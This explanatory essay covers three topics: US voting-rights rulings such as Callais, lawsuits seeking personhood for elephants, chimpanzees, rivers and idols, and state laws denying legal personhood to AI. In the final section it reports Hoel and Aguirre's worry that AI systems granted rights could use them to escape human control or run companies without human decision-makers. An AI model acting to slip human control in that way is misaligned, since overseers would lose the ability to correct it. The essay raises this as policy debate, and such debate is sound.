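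Whether courts judge a voting rule by its effect or its purpose often decides who wins. Mobile, Alabama, elected its three commissioners in citywide votes, and its Black residents, 35% of the population, had never elected a candidate of their choice. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not proved that the city intended this result. Kagan reports that private plaintiffs filed 60 such lawsuits in the year before the ruling and 10 in the year after.

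Congress responded in 1982 by amending Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The section now covers any voting practice that has the effect of taking away or weakening people's votes because of their race. The test is whether members of a racial group have "less opportunity" than others to elect the representatives they want. As a compromise with senators who feared racial quotas, Congress also specified that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its numbers.

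In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court turned this into a test. Minority voters had to show that they were numerous enough and lived close enough together to form a majority in a sensibly shaped district, that they tended to support the same candidates, and that white voters usually defeated those candidates by voting together. A judge would then consider all the circumstances, including past discrimination, without requiring proof that legislators had intended to discriminate.

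### Partisan maps and *Rucho*

Federal courts do not apply a comparable test to maps that favour a party. In 2016 a Republican leader in North Carolina's legislature said openly that he wanted a map with ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones because he did not think eleven to two was possible. Democrats in Maryland had drawn a map to take a seat from Republicans. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Supreme Court considered both maps and held by five votes to four that federal judges cannot decide claims that a map unfairly favours a party.

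Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that extremely partisan maps produce results that "reasonably seem unjust". But the Constitution does not promise a party seats in proportion to its votes, and he saw no legal standard for deciding how much partisanship is too much. He left the problem to Congress, state courts and state laws.

Kagan, dissenting, thought computer-generated maps supplied a standard. An expert had generated 3,000 maps of North Carolina using the legislature's own criteria except partisan advantage, and every one would have produced at least one more Democratic seat than the real map. This method avoids the problem of the neat squares because the simulated maps account for where voters live. It doesn't settle how unusual a map must be to be unlawful, but a court could at least have struck down a map more extreme than all 3,000 alternatives.

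### *Callais* and the overlap of race and party

In many Southern districts, both questions arise at once, because most Black voters there support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans. Louisiana's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. A federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2, so the legislature drew a second such district. It ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Legislators chose that route partly to protect prominent Republicans, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. Phillip Callais and other voters sued, arguing that the state had sorted people by race.

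On 29 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three. Justice Samuel Alito held that the Constitution almost never lets a state use race in this way and that Section 2 had not required the second district. In his reading, a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" that it deliberately gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

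Alito kept the *Gingles* test in name but changed what each part requires. Challengers who offer an alternative map may not use race to draw it, and it must achieve all of the state's lawful aims, including partisan ones, just as well as the state's own map does. They must also show that white and Black voters differ in ways that party loyalty cannot explain. Evidence of older discrimination now carries much less weight.

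The requirement about partisan aims is the hardest to meet. Suppose that in the town of 50 voters, all 20 supporters of B are Black, all 30 supporters of A are white, and the council draws the lines that give A all five seats. If the council says that was its aim, the Black voters must produce a map that achieves it and also lets them elect someone from B, which is impossible. The council's map would look the same whether it was thinking only about party or about race.

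Alito had substantial reasons for resolving that uncertainty in the state's favour. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids only deliberate discrimination, and earlier cases held that Congress cannot enlarge a right while claiming to enforce it. After *Rucho*, Democrats also had an incentive to present partisan complaints as racial ones. A legislature that draws a majority-Black district has to assume that Black voters want the same things, which the Court has often called a stereotype.

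Kagan replied that Congress had considered and rejected a test of purpose in 1982 because legislatures can nearly always find a neutral reason for what they do. She imagined a circular county, 90% Black, that a legislature slices like a pie among six mostly white districts. She argued that even those voters would lose under the new test. Karlan (2026), in *Bang, Bang, Bang*, similarly argues that the ruling reduces Section 2 to the ban on deliberate discrimination already in the Constitution.

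Alito left some room for challenges. If maps drawn to a state's own criteria keep including majority-Black districts, and the state rejects all of them without a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive. That rule might have helped the challengers of Tuskegee's boundary, since Alabama had only one effective party in 1957 and nobody could have passed the line off as partisan. It will seldom help challengers in a state where two parties compete and voters divide between them largely by race.

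Under the ruling, legislators also benefit from announcing a partisan aim. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Court upheld a very similar challenge to Alabama's map. Alito distinguished that case partly by noting that Alabama had not defended its map on partisan grounds.

### After the ruling

Florida's legislature approved a new map on the day of the decision. Based on the 2024 presidential vote, the map would move four seats to Republicans, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Tennessee broke up a majority-minority district in Memphis and openly said its purpose was partisan. The effects went beyond Congress. Bedillion (2026), in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*, reports that Black voters in Mississippi lost a court victory that would have led to special elections for the state's supreme court under fairer maps.

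The first elections under these maps went badly for the people who drew them. Schoenherr (2026), in *WashU Expert*, quotes the law professor Travis Crum, who counted six Southern states that redrew their maps and four where Republicans failed to benefit. On 5 November, Louisiana's redrawn seat was still heading for a run-off. In Alabama, the Democrat Shomari Figures won nearly 54% of the vote and kept a seat that Republicans had redrawn against him, according to News From The States' *Trump’s gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (2026).

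Crum credits unusually high Black turnout, which he sees partly as a backlash against the ruling, and says nobody can know whether it will last. That year also had the biggest Democratic wave in 50 years, according to Greene (2026) in *Why Did Republican Redistricting Fail to Stop the Blue Wave?*. Cracking a group usually means winning several districts by modest margins, as in the town's 6–4 districts, so a large swing can flip all of them at once.

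Simulations give a better idea of what the law had been preventing. In *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition*, Kenny, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated many congressional maps and counted the districts where minority voters could usually elect the candidates they preferred. In maps drawn without regard to race or party, dropping the old Section 2 rules eliminated only about two such districts nationwide, because many minority voters live close together and ordinary maps tend to keep them in one district. When the maps were drawn to give the party in power as many safe seats as possible, the number fell by about 15, roughly half the current total.

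Kenny and colleagues present these figures as a range of possibilities, not a forecast, and some states may hold back. The gap between the figures suggests that Section 2 had mostly protected minority voters from lines drawn deliberately to weaken their votes, and had given them few seats that a neutral map would not. It did this without requiring proof of that intent.

Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, said voting had already begun when the ruling came, but that his state would need new congressional districts before 2028. He welcomed the ruling for returning authority to the states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court scrambles 2026 maps, sets up larger redistricting fight beyond*. Every state with more than one seat will have to review its district lines after the 2030 census.

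## Animals, rivers and idols in court

L. A. Nixon in El Paso and Charles Gomillion in Tuskegee decided for themselves whether to sue and what to ask for. An elephant, a river or a temple idol can't, so whoever brings its claim also decides what to ask for. American judges have refused to treat elephants and chimpanzees as legal persons, often because animals cannot bear legal duties. A river or an idol can't obey a law either, but New Zealand's Parliament has made a river a legal person, and Indian courts have accepted Hindu idols as legal persons for well over a century.

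### Habeas corpus for a chimpanzee

In a habeas corpus case, the captor must justify the detention or release the prisoner. The captor may be a private person, and a stranger may bring the case. In 1852 Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, brought one for eight people enslaved by Juliet Lemmon, who was taking them from Virginia to Texas by way of New York. A judge freed them, and the state's highest court upheld that decision in 1860.

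The Nonhuman Rights Project has tried to use the same procedure for chimpanzees and elephants, species for which scientists have good evidence of self-awareness, long memory and grief. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, the group argued that the laws on keeping wild animals were inadequate, and its lawyer did not accuse the owners of Tommy the chimpanzee of breaking them. Welfare laws mostly regulate how people treat an animal, whereas the group wanted the judges to consider whether anyone could keep Tommy captive at all.

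The judges answered that Tommy failed their duties test. They thought corporations passed it because corporations bear duties in return for their rights. They also quoted a law dictionary that defines a person by "rights and duties". Kurki reports the group's objection that many scholars cited in the ruling require only either rights or duties, not both.

Infants are the obvious problem for this test. Judge Eugene Fahey of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, pointed out in 2018 that nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for a baby or for a parent with dementia, though neither can bear duties. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), Chief Judge Janet DiFiore relied on the species as a whole, as the *Lavery* judges had, and wrote that animals can bear duties "neither individually nor collectively".

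Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting in the same case, thought this reply abandoned the theory behind the duties test. A social contract binds those who agree to it, and no version of the theory allows some members of a species to agree on behalf of the rest. Infants promise nothing in exchange for their rights, so the test doesn't explain why they have them. Wilson's explanation was that people give infants rights because they want to, and that they could do the same for animals. He accused the majority of confusing the ability to confer rights, which only humans have, with the ability to hold them.

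### The elephant at the Bronx Zoo

The 2022 case concerned Happy, an Asian elephant taken from the wild when she was about a year old. She had lived at the Bronx Zoo since 1977. Other elephants injured her first companion so badly that the zoo put the companion down, and it later put down a second companion who had fallen ill. Since 2006, Happy had lived apart from other elephants, next to one she did not get along with. She was the first elephant to recognise herself in a mirror. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the court to send her to a sanctuary.

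The judges refused, by five votes to two, to extend habeas corpus to an animal. DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence made no difference. Judge Jenny Rivera, one of the two dissenters, called this circular, since the question was whether a nonhuman could have the same right.

The majority had better arguments. The group wanted Happy moved from one place of confinement to another, rather than set free, because an elephant can't live on its own in the Bronx. DiFiore took this as an admission that Happy had no right to liberty. Wilson replied that judges had often used habeas corpus to move children from one household to another. The comparison is apt, because a small child can't live alone either.

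The majority also worried about later cases. If elephants qualify and ants do not, judges would have to decide about dolphins, dogs and pigs, many of which live in tighter confinement than Happy did. Farmers, medical researchers and pet owners might have to defend themselves in court. The test would also be dangerous because judges would rank living beings by intelligence, and nobody may rank humans that way when deciding who has a right to liberty.

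Wilson wanted to proceed one animal at a time. He observed that earlier rulings in favour of enslaved people had not brought a flood of similar cases, and asked whether anyone would now regret it if they had. He thought claims for dogs and cows would fail because people have bred them to live in confinement. That reasoning would reassure farmers, but it would also let breeders decide which animals can have rights.

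The dissenters disagreed about what should happen next. Wilson would have ordered a hearing to weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her. He thought the zoo's interest was small because it had already decided to acquire no more elephants. The outcome of a hearing was uncertain. The zoo's chief veterinarian said that a move would cause Happy "substantial stress", while the group's experts had described elephants in general without commenting on Happy's own condition. Rivera would have sent Happy straight to a 2,300-acre sanctuary in California. Rivera thought captivity itself harms an autonomous animal, however good its care.

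Besides the cases about slaves, Rivera cited an 1879 case in which the federal government argued that Native Americans were not "persons" who could seek the writ. A judge in Nebraska ruled against the government. The majority called the comparison with animals "odious". Wilson and Rivera had anticipated the complaint and denied equating anyone with an elephant. Their narrower point was that judges had heard such cases even when the people involved lacked other legal rights.

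### Later rulings on elephants and chimpanzees

The Colorado Supreme Court was unanimous in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). It had little need for the duties test because it had a statute to interpret. A general definition in state law extends "person" to individuals, corporations and any "other legal entity". Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote that legislators would have been explicit if they had meant to make a change as large as letting animals sue.

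Lord Loreburn used nearly the same argument in 1908 against the women graduates who wanted to vote in Scotland. The argument is stronger in Colorado, because a woman was already a person in ordinary English and an elephant is not. It also avoids the problem of infants, who are human individuals whether or not they can bear duties. But it doesn't justify leaving elephants out, and Berkenkotter did not claim that it did. She directed the group to the legislature.

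In October 2025, Judge Matthew Ackerman (2025) and two colleagues in Michigan held in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* that seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo were not persons. They drew on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who based human ownership of animals on the Book of Genesis. They also returned to the social contract, taking from Blackstone the idea that a person gives up some natural liberty and agrees to obey the community's laws, which chimpanzees cannot do.

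In July 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented, objecting that the reasoning would also deny habeas corpus to humans who cannot make decisions because of age or infirmity. She added that philosophers such as John Locke believed people had natural rights before any society existed, in which case rights can't be given in exchange for joining one. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) asked the court in August to reconsider.

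A Pennsylvania appeals court gave the bluntest refusal that October. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Judge Kunselman (2026) called five elephants "chattels" (movable property) and wrote that chattels "have no right to the Great Writ". This is historically wrong, since the eight people whom Louis Napoleon helped to free were chattels under Virginia law. The order sets no precedent, and the trial judge whose opinion it adopted had relied on the more defensible ground that "person" in the state's habeas statute means a human being.

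The next ruling may come from the Hawaii Supreme Court, where an animal rights organisation has argued that two Asian elephants should go to a sanctuary, according to blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026).

A few judges in other countries have been more willing to rule in favour of animals. Wilson cited an Argentine judge who granted habeas corpus in 2016 to Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo in Mendoza, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. He also cited a 2017 Colombian ruling in favour of a bear, but it is weak support because other Colombian judges reversed it within weeks and the Constitutional Court later agreed with them.

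### A river with two guardians

The Māori tribes, or *iwi*, of the Whanganui River in New Zealand had protested against the Crown's control of the river since the nineteenth century. Parliament settled their claims in 2017 with the Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act, which gives Te Awa Tupua the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. Te Awa Tupua is the whole river system from the mountains to the sea, including what the Act calls its "metaphysical elements". The *iwi* regard the river as an ancestor. Ownership did not fit that relationship, and legal personhood gave lawyers a way to express it.

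Two people act for the river through an office called Te Pou Tupua. The *iwi* with interests in the river nominate one and the Crown nominates the other. They must act in the river's interests. They can speak for it in court and in planning decisions, hold the parts of the riverbed that the Crown used to own, and administer a fund of NZ$30 million for its health. They cannot sell the riverbed. Three advisers support them, and a larger group that includes local councils and river users draws up a strategy.

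These powers are narrower than "legal person" might suggest. The guardians have no general veto over projects on the river. Parliament preserved existing private property rights and did not give the river ownership of its water. Officials who make decisions under other laws must take the river's status into account, but a power company can keep diverting water from the river's upper reaches under its existing permission.

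The river's "duties and liabilities" are a problem for the *Lavery* judges. A river can't perform duties, so its guardians perform them for it, much as an infant's guardian pays the tax on a house the infant owns. A legislature could do the same for a chimpanzee by creating a trust and making its trustee pay for any damage the animal caused. An opponent could reply that Parliament supplied money, named guardians and limited their powers, none of which a judge in a habeas case can easily do. That is a good argument for leaving the decision to legislators, but it doesn't depend on whether the animal understands its duties.

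### The Ganges, the Yamuna and the Mar Menor

In the same month as the New Zealand Act, two judges of the High Court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries to be legal persons, with the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. The case, *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand* (2017), had begun as a dispute about encroachment on public land. The judges relied partly on the rivers' sacredness to Hindus and on earlier decisions about idols.

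The judges appointed three officials to act as the rivers' parents: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's most senior civil servant, and the state's chief lawyer, called the advocate general. These officials had the staff and authority to protect a river. But a polluted river's most obvious claim is against the government that let sewage flow into it, and the advocate general would have had to bring that claim against his own client.

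The state government objected for other reasons. Both rivers also flow through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no power. The state also asked whether flood victims could now sue its chief civil servant for damages. The judges had given the rivers liabilities without saying who would pay or from what funds. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017 without deciding these questions.

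Spain's legislators used a different kind of representation for the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon on the south-east coast. Fertiliser from nearby farms had fed algae that used up the oxygen in the water, and in 2019 and 2021 tonnes of dead fish washed ashore. More than 600,000 people signed a petition for a law to make the lagoon a legal person, and parliament passed one in 2022. The lagoon and its basin now have rights to exist, to develop naturally, and to be protected and restored.

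A committee of thirteen represents the lagoon. The national and regional governments each choose three members, and the other seven represent citizens. The petition's organisers fill those seven seats at first. Scientists advise separately. Anyone may also sue in the lagoon's name and recover the costs if they win. If the committee does nothing because its government members want to protect local farms, a fisherman or a schoolteacher can sue without its permission. However, nobody checks in advance whether the person suing is competent, and someone who sues on poor evidence and loses could make the lagoon's next case harder.

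The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, arguing among other things that it was too vague and that giving a lagoon legal personality was incompatible with human dignity. In November 2024 Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law over dissents. The majority reasoned that the constitution requires public authorities to protect the environment and leaves legislators free to use legal personality to do it. The judges in Uttarakhand had no comparable statute to rely on.

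### What an idol wants

Indian law has a practical reason for treating idols as persons. Worshippers give land and money to a temple for the service of its deity. After the donors die, a manager, called a *shebait*, looks after the property, and the manager's family may do so for generations and come to think of it as their own. If the deity owns the property, the *shebait* can only manage it for the deity's benefit. As with a corporation that owns a toll bridge, this arrangement doesn't depend on what the owner can think or feel.

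In *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), members of a Calcutta family took turns looking after their household idol. One wanted to move it to his own house during his turn, and others objected. The case reached the Privy Council in London, where Lord Shaw refused to treat the idol as a mere movable chattel, the category Kunselman later used for elephants. Shaw held that an idol could sue and be sued, and that its *shebait*, or custodian, had powers like those of the manager of an infant heir's estate.

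He also held that the family had to respect the idol's will about where it should live. That will was hard to prove, because each relative was likely to claim that it matched his own. Shaw therefore wanted the court to appoint a disinterested "next friend", a person who conducts a lawsuit for someone who can't, to speak for the idol alone. He also wanted the women of the family to take part, since they worshipped the idol too and the men had argued over it without them.

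The Supreme Court of India considered the limits of this doctrine in the Ayodhya judgment of November 2019. A mosque had stood on the disputed site in northern India since the sixteenth century, and many Hindus believe the god Ram was born there. In 1989 a retired judge, Deoki Nandan Agarwala, sued as next friend of two plaintiffs, the deity and the birthplace. A Hindu crowd tore down the mosque in 1992 while the litigation was pending.

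All five justices accepted the deity as a legal person, but not the land. When an idol owns land, other people can still prove in court that the land is theirs. If the land is itself a person, nobody can own it, and every competing claim fails without the court examining the evidence. One community's devotion would then settle a property dispute with people who did not share it. The justices also saw no need to recognize the land as a person, because the deity's legal personality already protected the worshippers' purpose.

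The deity's side still won. The justices found the Hindu evidence of possession stronger, ordered the government to set up a trust to build a temple, and awarded five acres elsewhere for a mosque. Critics dispute how the justices weighed the evidence, and a Muslim litigant may see little difference between losing on the evidence and losing on a definition. But if the justices had accepted the land as a person, they would not have had to weigh the evidence at all. Because they did, they had to publish their reasons for preferring one side's evidence, and readers can test those reasons.

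The justices also had to decide who could speak for the deity. A Hindu monastic order, the Nirmohi Akhara, said that only it could sue because it was the *shebait*, but they found that it had not proved it held that role. They added that even a genuine *shebait* loses the exclusive right to sue if it acts against the deity's interests, and a worshipper may then sue as next friend.

### Who benefits from the guardianship

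The results bear little relation to what the claimants can do or feel:

| Claimant | Who decided | Legal person? | Who speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy the elephant | New York judges | No | Nobody with legal authority to seek her release |
| Whanganui River | New Zealand's Parliament | Yes | One nominee of the *iwi* and one of the Crown |
| Ganges and Yamuna | Uttarakhand judges | Yes, until the Supreme Court suspended the ruling | Three government officials |
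| Mar Menor | Spain's parliament | Yes | A committee, or anyone who sues in its name |
| Hindu idols | Judges, following religious custom | Yes | A *shebait* or a next friend |
| The land at Ayodhya | India's Supreme Court | No | A next friend tried to |

Happy could suffer and recognise herself in a mirror, but the New York court still rejected the petition brought for her. The burden on other people explains more of the pattern than these abilities do. New Zealand's Parliament left water and private property rights as they were, while the New York majority worried about farms and laboratories, and the Indian justices worried about everyone else with a claim to the site. This is only a rough guide because there are so few cases, and the Mar Menor law may be an exception, since it could prove expensive for farmers.

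Recognition doesn't guarantee that the ward benefits, because a guardian can use the ward's name to get something for himself. The risk is greatest when nobody can check the ward's interests except by asking the guardian. A court has no way to measure which house an idol prefers, so a relative who wants the idol in his own house has a strong incentive to claim that it wants to move there. The Mar Menor's interests are easier to check, because anyone with the right equipment can measure nitrates in the water and show that its committee is failing.

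Agarwala's role at Ayodhya is harder to judge. He was a leader of the Vishva Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation that was campaigning for a temple on the site, so the deity's victory was also his organisation's. A devout Hindu could reply that the deity would want a temple, so the guardian and the ward agreed. An outsider cannot tell whether they agreed or the organisation was using the deity's name for its own campaign.

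The same question arises about the Nonhuman Rights Project. Its mission is to win legal rights for animals, and a precedent would advance that mission more than a larger enclosure for Happy would. It also preferred to choose her sanctuary itself. Someone appointed to look after only Happy's interests might have accepted improvements at the zoo or decided that, at her age, she was better off staying.

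The trial judge in the Colorado case noticed the problem, but he ruled that the group could not act as the elephants' next friend because it had not shown that it could speak for them better than the zoo could. This is an odd test. Under it, Juliet Lemmon could have claimed to speak for the eight people she owned better than Louis Napoleon, because she knew them and he was a stranger. Those eight could at least have told the judge if Napoleon had misunderstood what they wanted, whereas an elephant can't correct her keeper or her advocate, both of whom have something to gain.

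Lord Shaw's solution would suit the elephant better. A judge could appoint a veterinarian with no stake in the zoo's exhibits or in the precedent the group wants, who would examine her and report on whether a move would help her. A judge could also use New Zealand's method, in which two sides with different interests each nominate a guardian. But the judge would first have to accept that the elephant has an interest the court may hear, and no American court has yet done so in a habeas case.

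## Laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems

When the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a case brought on behalf of five elephants, it directed their advocates to the legislature. Some other states had already passed laws on who can be a legal person. Since 2022, four US states have passed laws that in some way exclude AI systems from legal personhood, and the earliest also dealt with animals and nature.

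### From Idaho to Tennessee

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, recounts how Representative Tammy Nichols warned her Idaho colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The law that followed, the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". A second sentence preserves the status of corporations, cities and other bodies that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Without it, someone might have argued that a corporation is an inanimate object and therefore not a person. The section does not define "personhood" or "artificial intelligence".

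Utah's 2024 statute is more precise. Courts, the legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven categories, including AI, plants and the weather. Utah defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, so an AI can have neither a human's status nor a company's. Corporations are still persons in Utah because they aren't on the list, although the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told senators that it defined personhood as "a human being, and that's it".

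The definition also leaves unclear whether Utah forbids only granting all the rights and obligations together or granting any one of them. A Utah judge who wanted to consider a single right for an elephant, as Judge Wilson did in Happy's case, would first have to decide whether one right amounts to "legal personhood". The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reported that the challenge, which argues that the legislature intruded on other branches' powers, was still pending in June.

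The other two states changed a definition instead. North Dakota's 2023 bill would at first have denied personhood even to corporations, but legislators rewrote it as a general definition of "person" for the state's statutes, so Liebman does not count it as a ban. In Tennessee's code, "person" no longer includes AI, software, hardware or "any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons in its title. Their original bill also defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate removed both definitions, as Legilist's *SB 837* (2025) records.

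In *Denying Personhood to AI* (May 2026), Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander identify bills to deny AI legal personhood in twelve states since 2022, and count North Dakota among the four that have enacted one. In a summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, they trace the bills to religious belief, worries about liability, child safety and opposition to legal rights for nature. Many of the bills share nearly identical text. Three months after voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, a state bill aimed at the river copied Utah's list of things that cannot be legal persons, so it also covered AI and atmospheric gases.

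### What the newer bills deny

Since 2025 most new bills have been about AI specifically. *Ohio House Bill 469* would declare that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Its definition of AI covers any system that can simulate humanlike thinking, including one that uses "rules-based logic", so it might include an old chess program.

Alexander and Caviola report in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin bills also list specific things an AI may not do. The enacted laws rule out the same things only by implication.

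| Measure | Outcome | What it denies an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Enacted | "Personhood", without a definition |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Enacted | Coverage by the word "person" in state statutes |
| Utah, 2024 | Enacted | The rights and obligations of individuals and other legal persons |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Enacted | Coverage by the word "person" in the state code |
| Oklahoma, 2026 | Passed the House 94–2 but not enacted | Legal personhood under the state's constitution and laws |
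| Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, 2025–26 | Not enacted as of September 2026 | Marrying, owning property, holding corporate office, bearing responsibility for harm |
| Kentucky, 2026 | Proposed in September | Being a person, or shielding anyone from criminal liability |

Liebman found that the backers of the Idaho and Utah laws shared a conservative political and religious outlook. But Kentucky's proposal comes from a Democrat, Representative Adrielle Camuel (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

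Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, cited the doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and said that a donkey's ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". *Legal Personhood of Potential People* observes that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people, and asks why a being's potential should count for an embryo and not for an AI. Claggett's view helps to explain the difference. On that view potential is irrelevant, because an embryo is already human and a machine never will be. The New York judges who ruled against Tommy the chimpanzee also relied on species, though not on theology.

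The last item in the Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin lists, unlike the others, spares the AI a burden. It is meant to stop owners and developers from blaming their software. But companies have found other defences. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had talked with its chatbot for months. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that it offered a service to which product-liability law did not apply. A federal judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. The arguments relied on users' rights and the nature of the business, so a company could make them just as easily in a state that bans AI personhood.

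### The case for closing the category early

Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue more carefully for exclusion in *The Rights Monster*. They treat two routes to personhood separately: the "natural" personhood of human beings, who have rights because of what they are, and the "juristic" personhood that the law gives companies because it is useful.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a single conscious subject that lasts over time and for whom things can go well or badly. They think the architecture of current AI systems makes consciousness unlikely. Even if a system were conscious, they argue, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness, because a frontier model runs as many copies with no single lasting self. Their argument concerns present systems and does not rule out artificial consciousness in principle, so it gives little support to a statute that declares every future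 system unconscious.

They also recommend "qualiaphobic" networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them rights would wrong nobody. Engineers would need to know which designs to avoid, but scientists still disagree about whether a digital system could be conscious at all.

Their second argument concerns control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) writes that giving AI systems rights means losing control of them, because "that's what rights are for". An AI with a few rights could use them to seek more, and unlike a company it could plead its own case. The worry is reasonable, because American corporations gained rights one at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) expects lawyers to use corporate rights cases as precedents for AI. But judges also refused corporations some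 rights, including the right not to incriminate themselves, so granting AI systems some rights need not lead to granting them all.

Hoel and Aguirre's most immediate concern is companies run by AI. They report that Delaware is exploring a type of single-member company that an AI agent would run entirely. The company would be the legal person, but the AI would decide how to use the company's money and rights, including its right to spend on elections. The reasoning of *Citizens United*, that corporations are associations of citizens, is hard to apply to a company with no human decision-makers.

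The enacted bans do little about this because, as Alexander and Caviola point out, they don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. The Ohio bill comes closer, since it would bar AI systems from holding corporate office. Hoel and Aguirre would go further and require human control of AI systems, a register of them, and decisions that a court can read.

### Many small companies and one large accident

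Even an AI company with dutiful human owners could fail to compensate the people it harms. In *Personhood for AI Entities*, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank addresses the economist's question about AI personhood, which is who bears the cost of harm (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

Suppose an owner runs 100 delivery robots with $10 million in capital, and one robot starts a fire that does $5 million of damage. If a single company runs all the robots, it pays for all the damage. If each robot is its own legal person with limited liability and $100,000 in capital, the victims get $100,000 and the owner keeps the other 99 robots. Putting five robots in each entity raises the payment only to $500,000.

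The split also gives the owner less reason to be careful. If the chance of such a fire is 1% a year, the single company expects to lose $50,000 a year, so a $10,000 inspection that prevents the fire is worth buying. With one robot per entity, the owner expects to lose only $1,000 and would skip the inspection. Owners of ordinary businesses can already use subsidiaries this way, but Zucca argues that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create. A rule that sets a minimum capital for each entity then becomes ineffective.

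Adding the entities back together would solve only part of the problem. If all 100 robots run on the same model, one defect could start 100 fires at once, and $10 million would not cover $500 million of damage. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but bears only a small fraction of the harm under current liability rules. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles and sells its loans. Such lenders must keep only 5% of the risk, but Zucca finds that the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the robots' owners can't pay.

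Insurance-style capital rules would not fix this either. A rule that requires enough capital to survive 99.5% of outcomes gives a firm almost no incentive to prevent a disaster with less than a 0.5% chance of happening. Zucca would therefore combine liability across entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability.

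Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could work with those rules in place, so he does not argue for an outright ban. A ban would not stop the splitting anyway, since an owner can put each robot in an ordinary company. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is more sceptical of new legal entities and warns of developers who "program autonomy into systems and then disclaim control".

### Why a ban may be premature

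Alexander and Caviola agree that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons, but they object to ruling it out for every later system. An autonomous agent might one day cause harm that no human could have foreseen, leaving nobody at fault to sue. If the agent had its own money, a court could take that money, and the agent might behave better to avoid losing it. The agent wouldn't need to be conscious to respond this way, but it would need goals that require resources.

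They partly answer this in their own essay by mentioning strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, as a possible solution for today's models. Strict liability should also work for a more autonomous agent, as long as it has a solvent owner. The case for giving an AI its own assets is therefore strongest when it has no solvent owner, but lawmakers may prefer to forbid that situation.

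Alexander and Caviola are more persuasive on how much to ban. They suggest denying AI systems only the rights that cause concern, such as marrying humans, voting, or access to the stock market. If personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties, as Kurki argues, a community can give an AI obligations without letting it vote or marry. This approach doesn't require anyone to decide what an AI really is. Its weakness, which Hoel and Aguirre identify, is that a legislature that grants rights separately may find each one easier to grant than the last.

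The bans also make no provision for new evidence. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25–30% that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He does not think those numbers call for precautions now. He proposes that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review.

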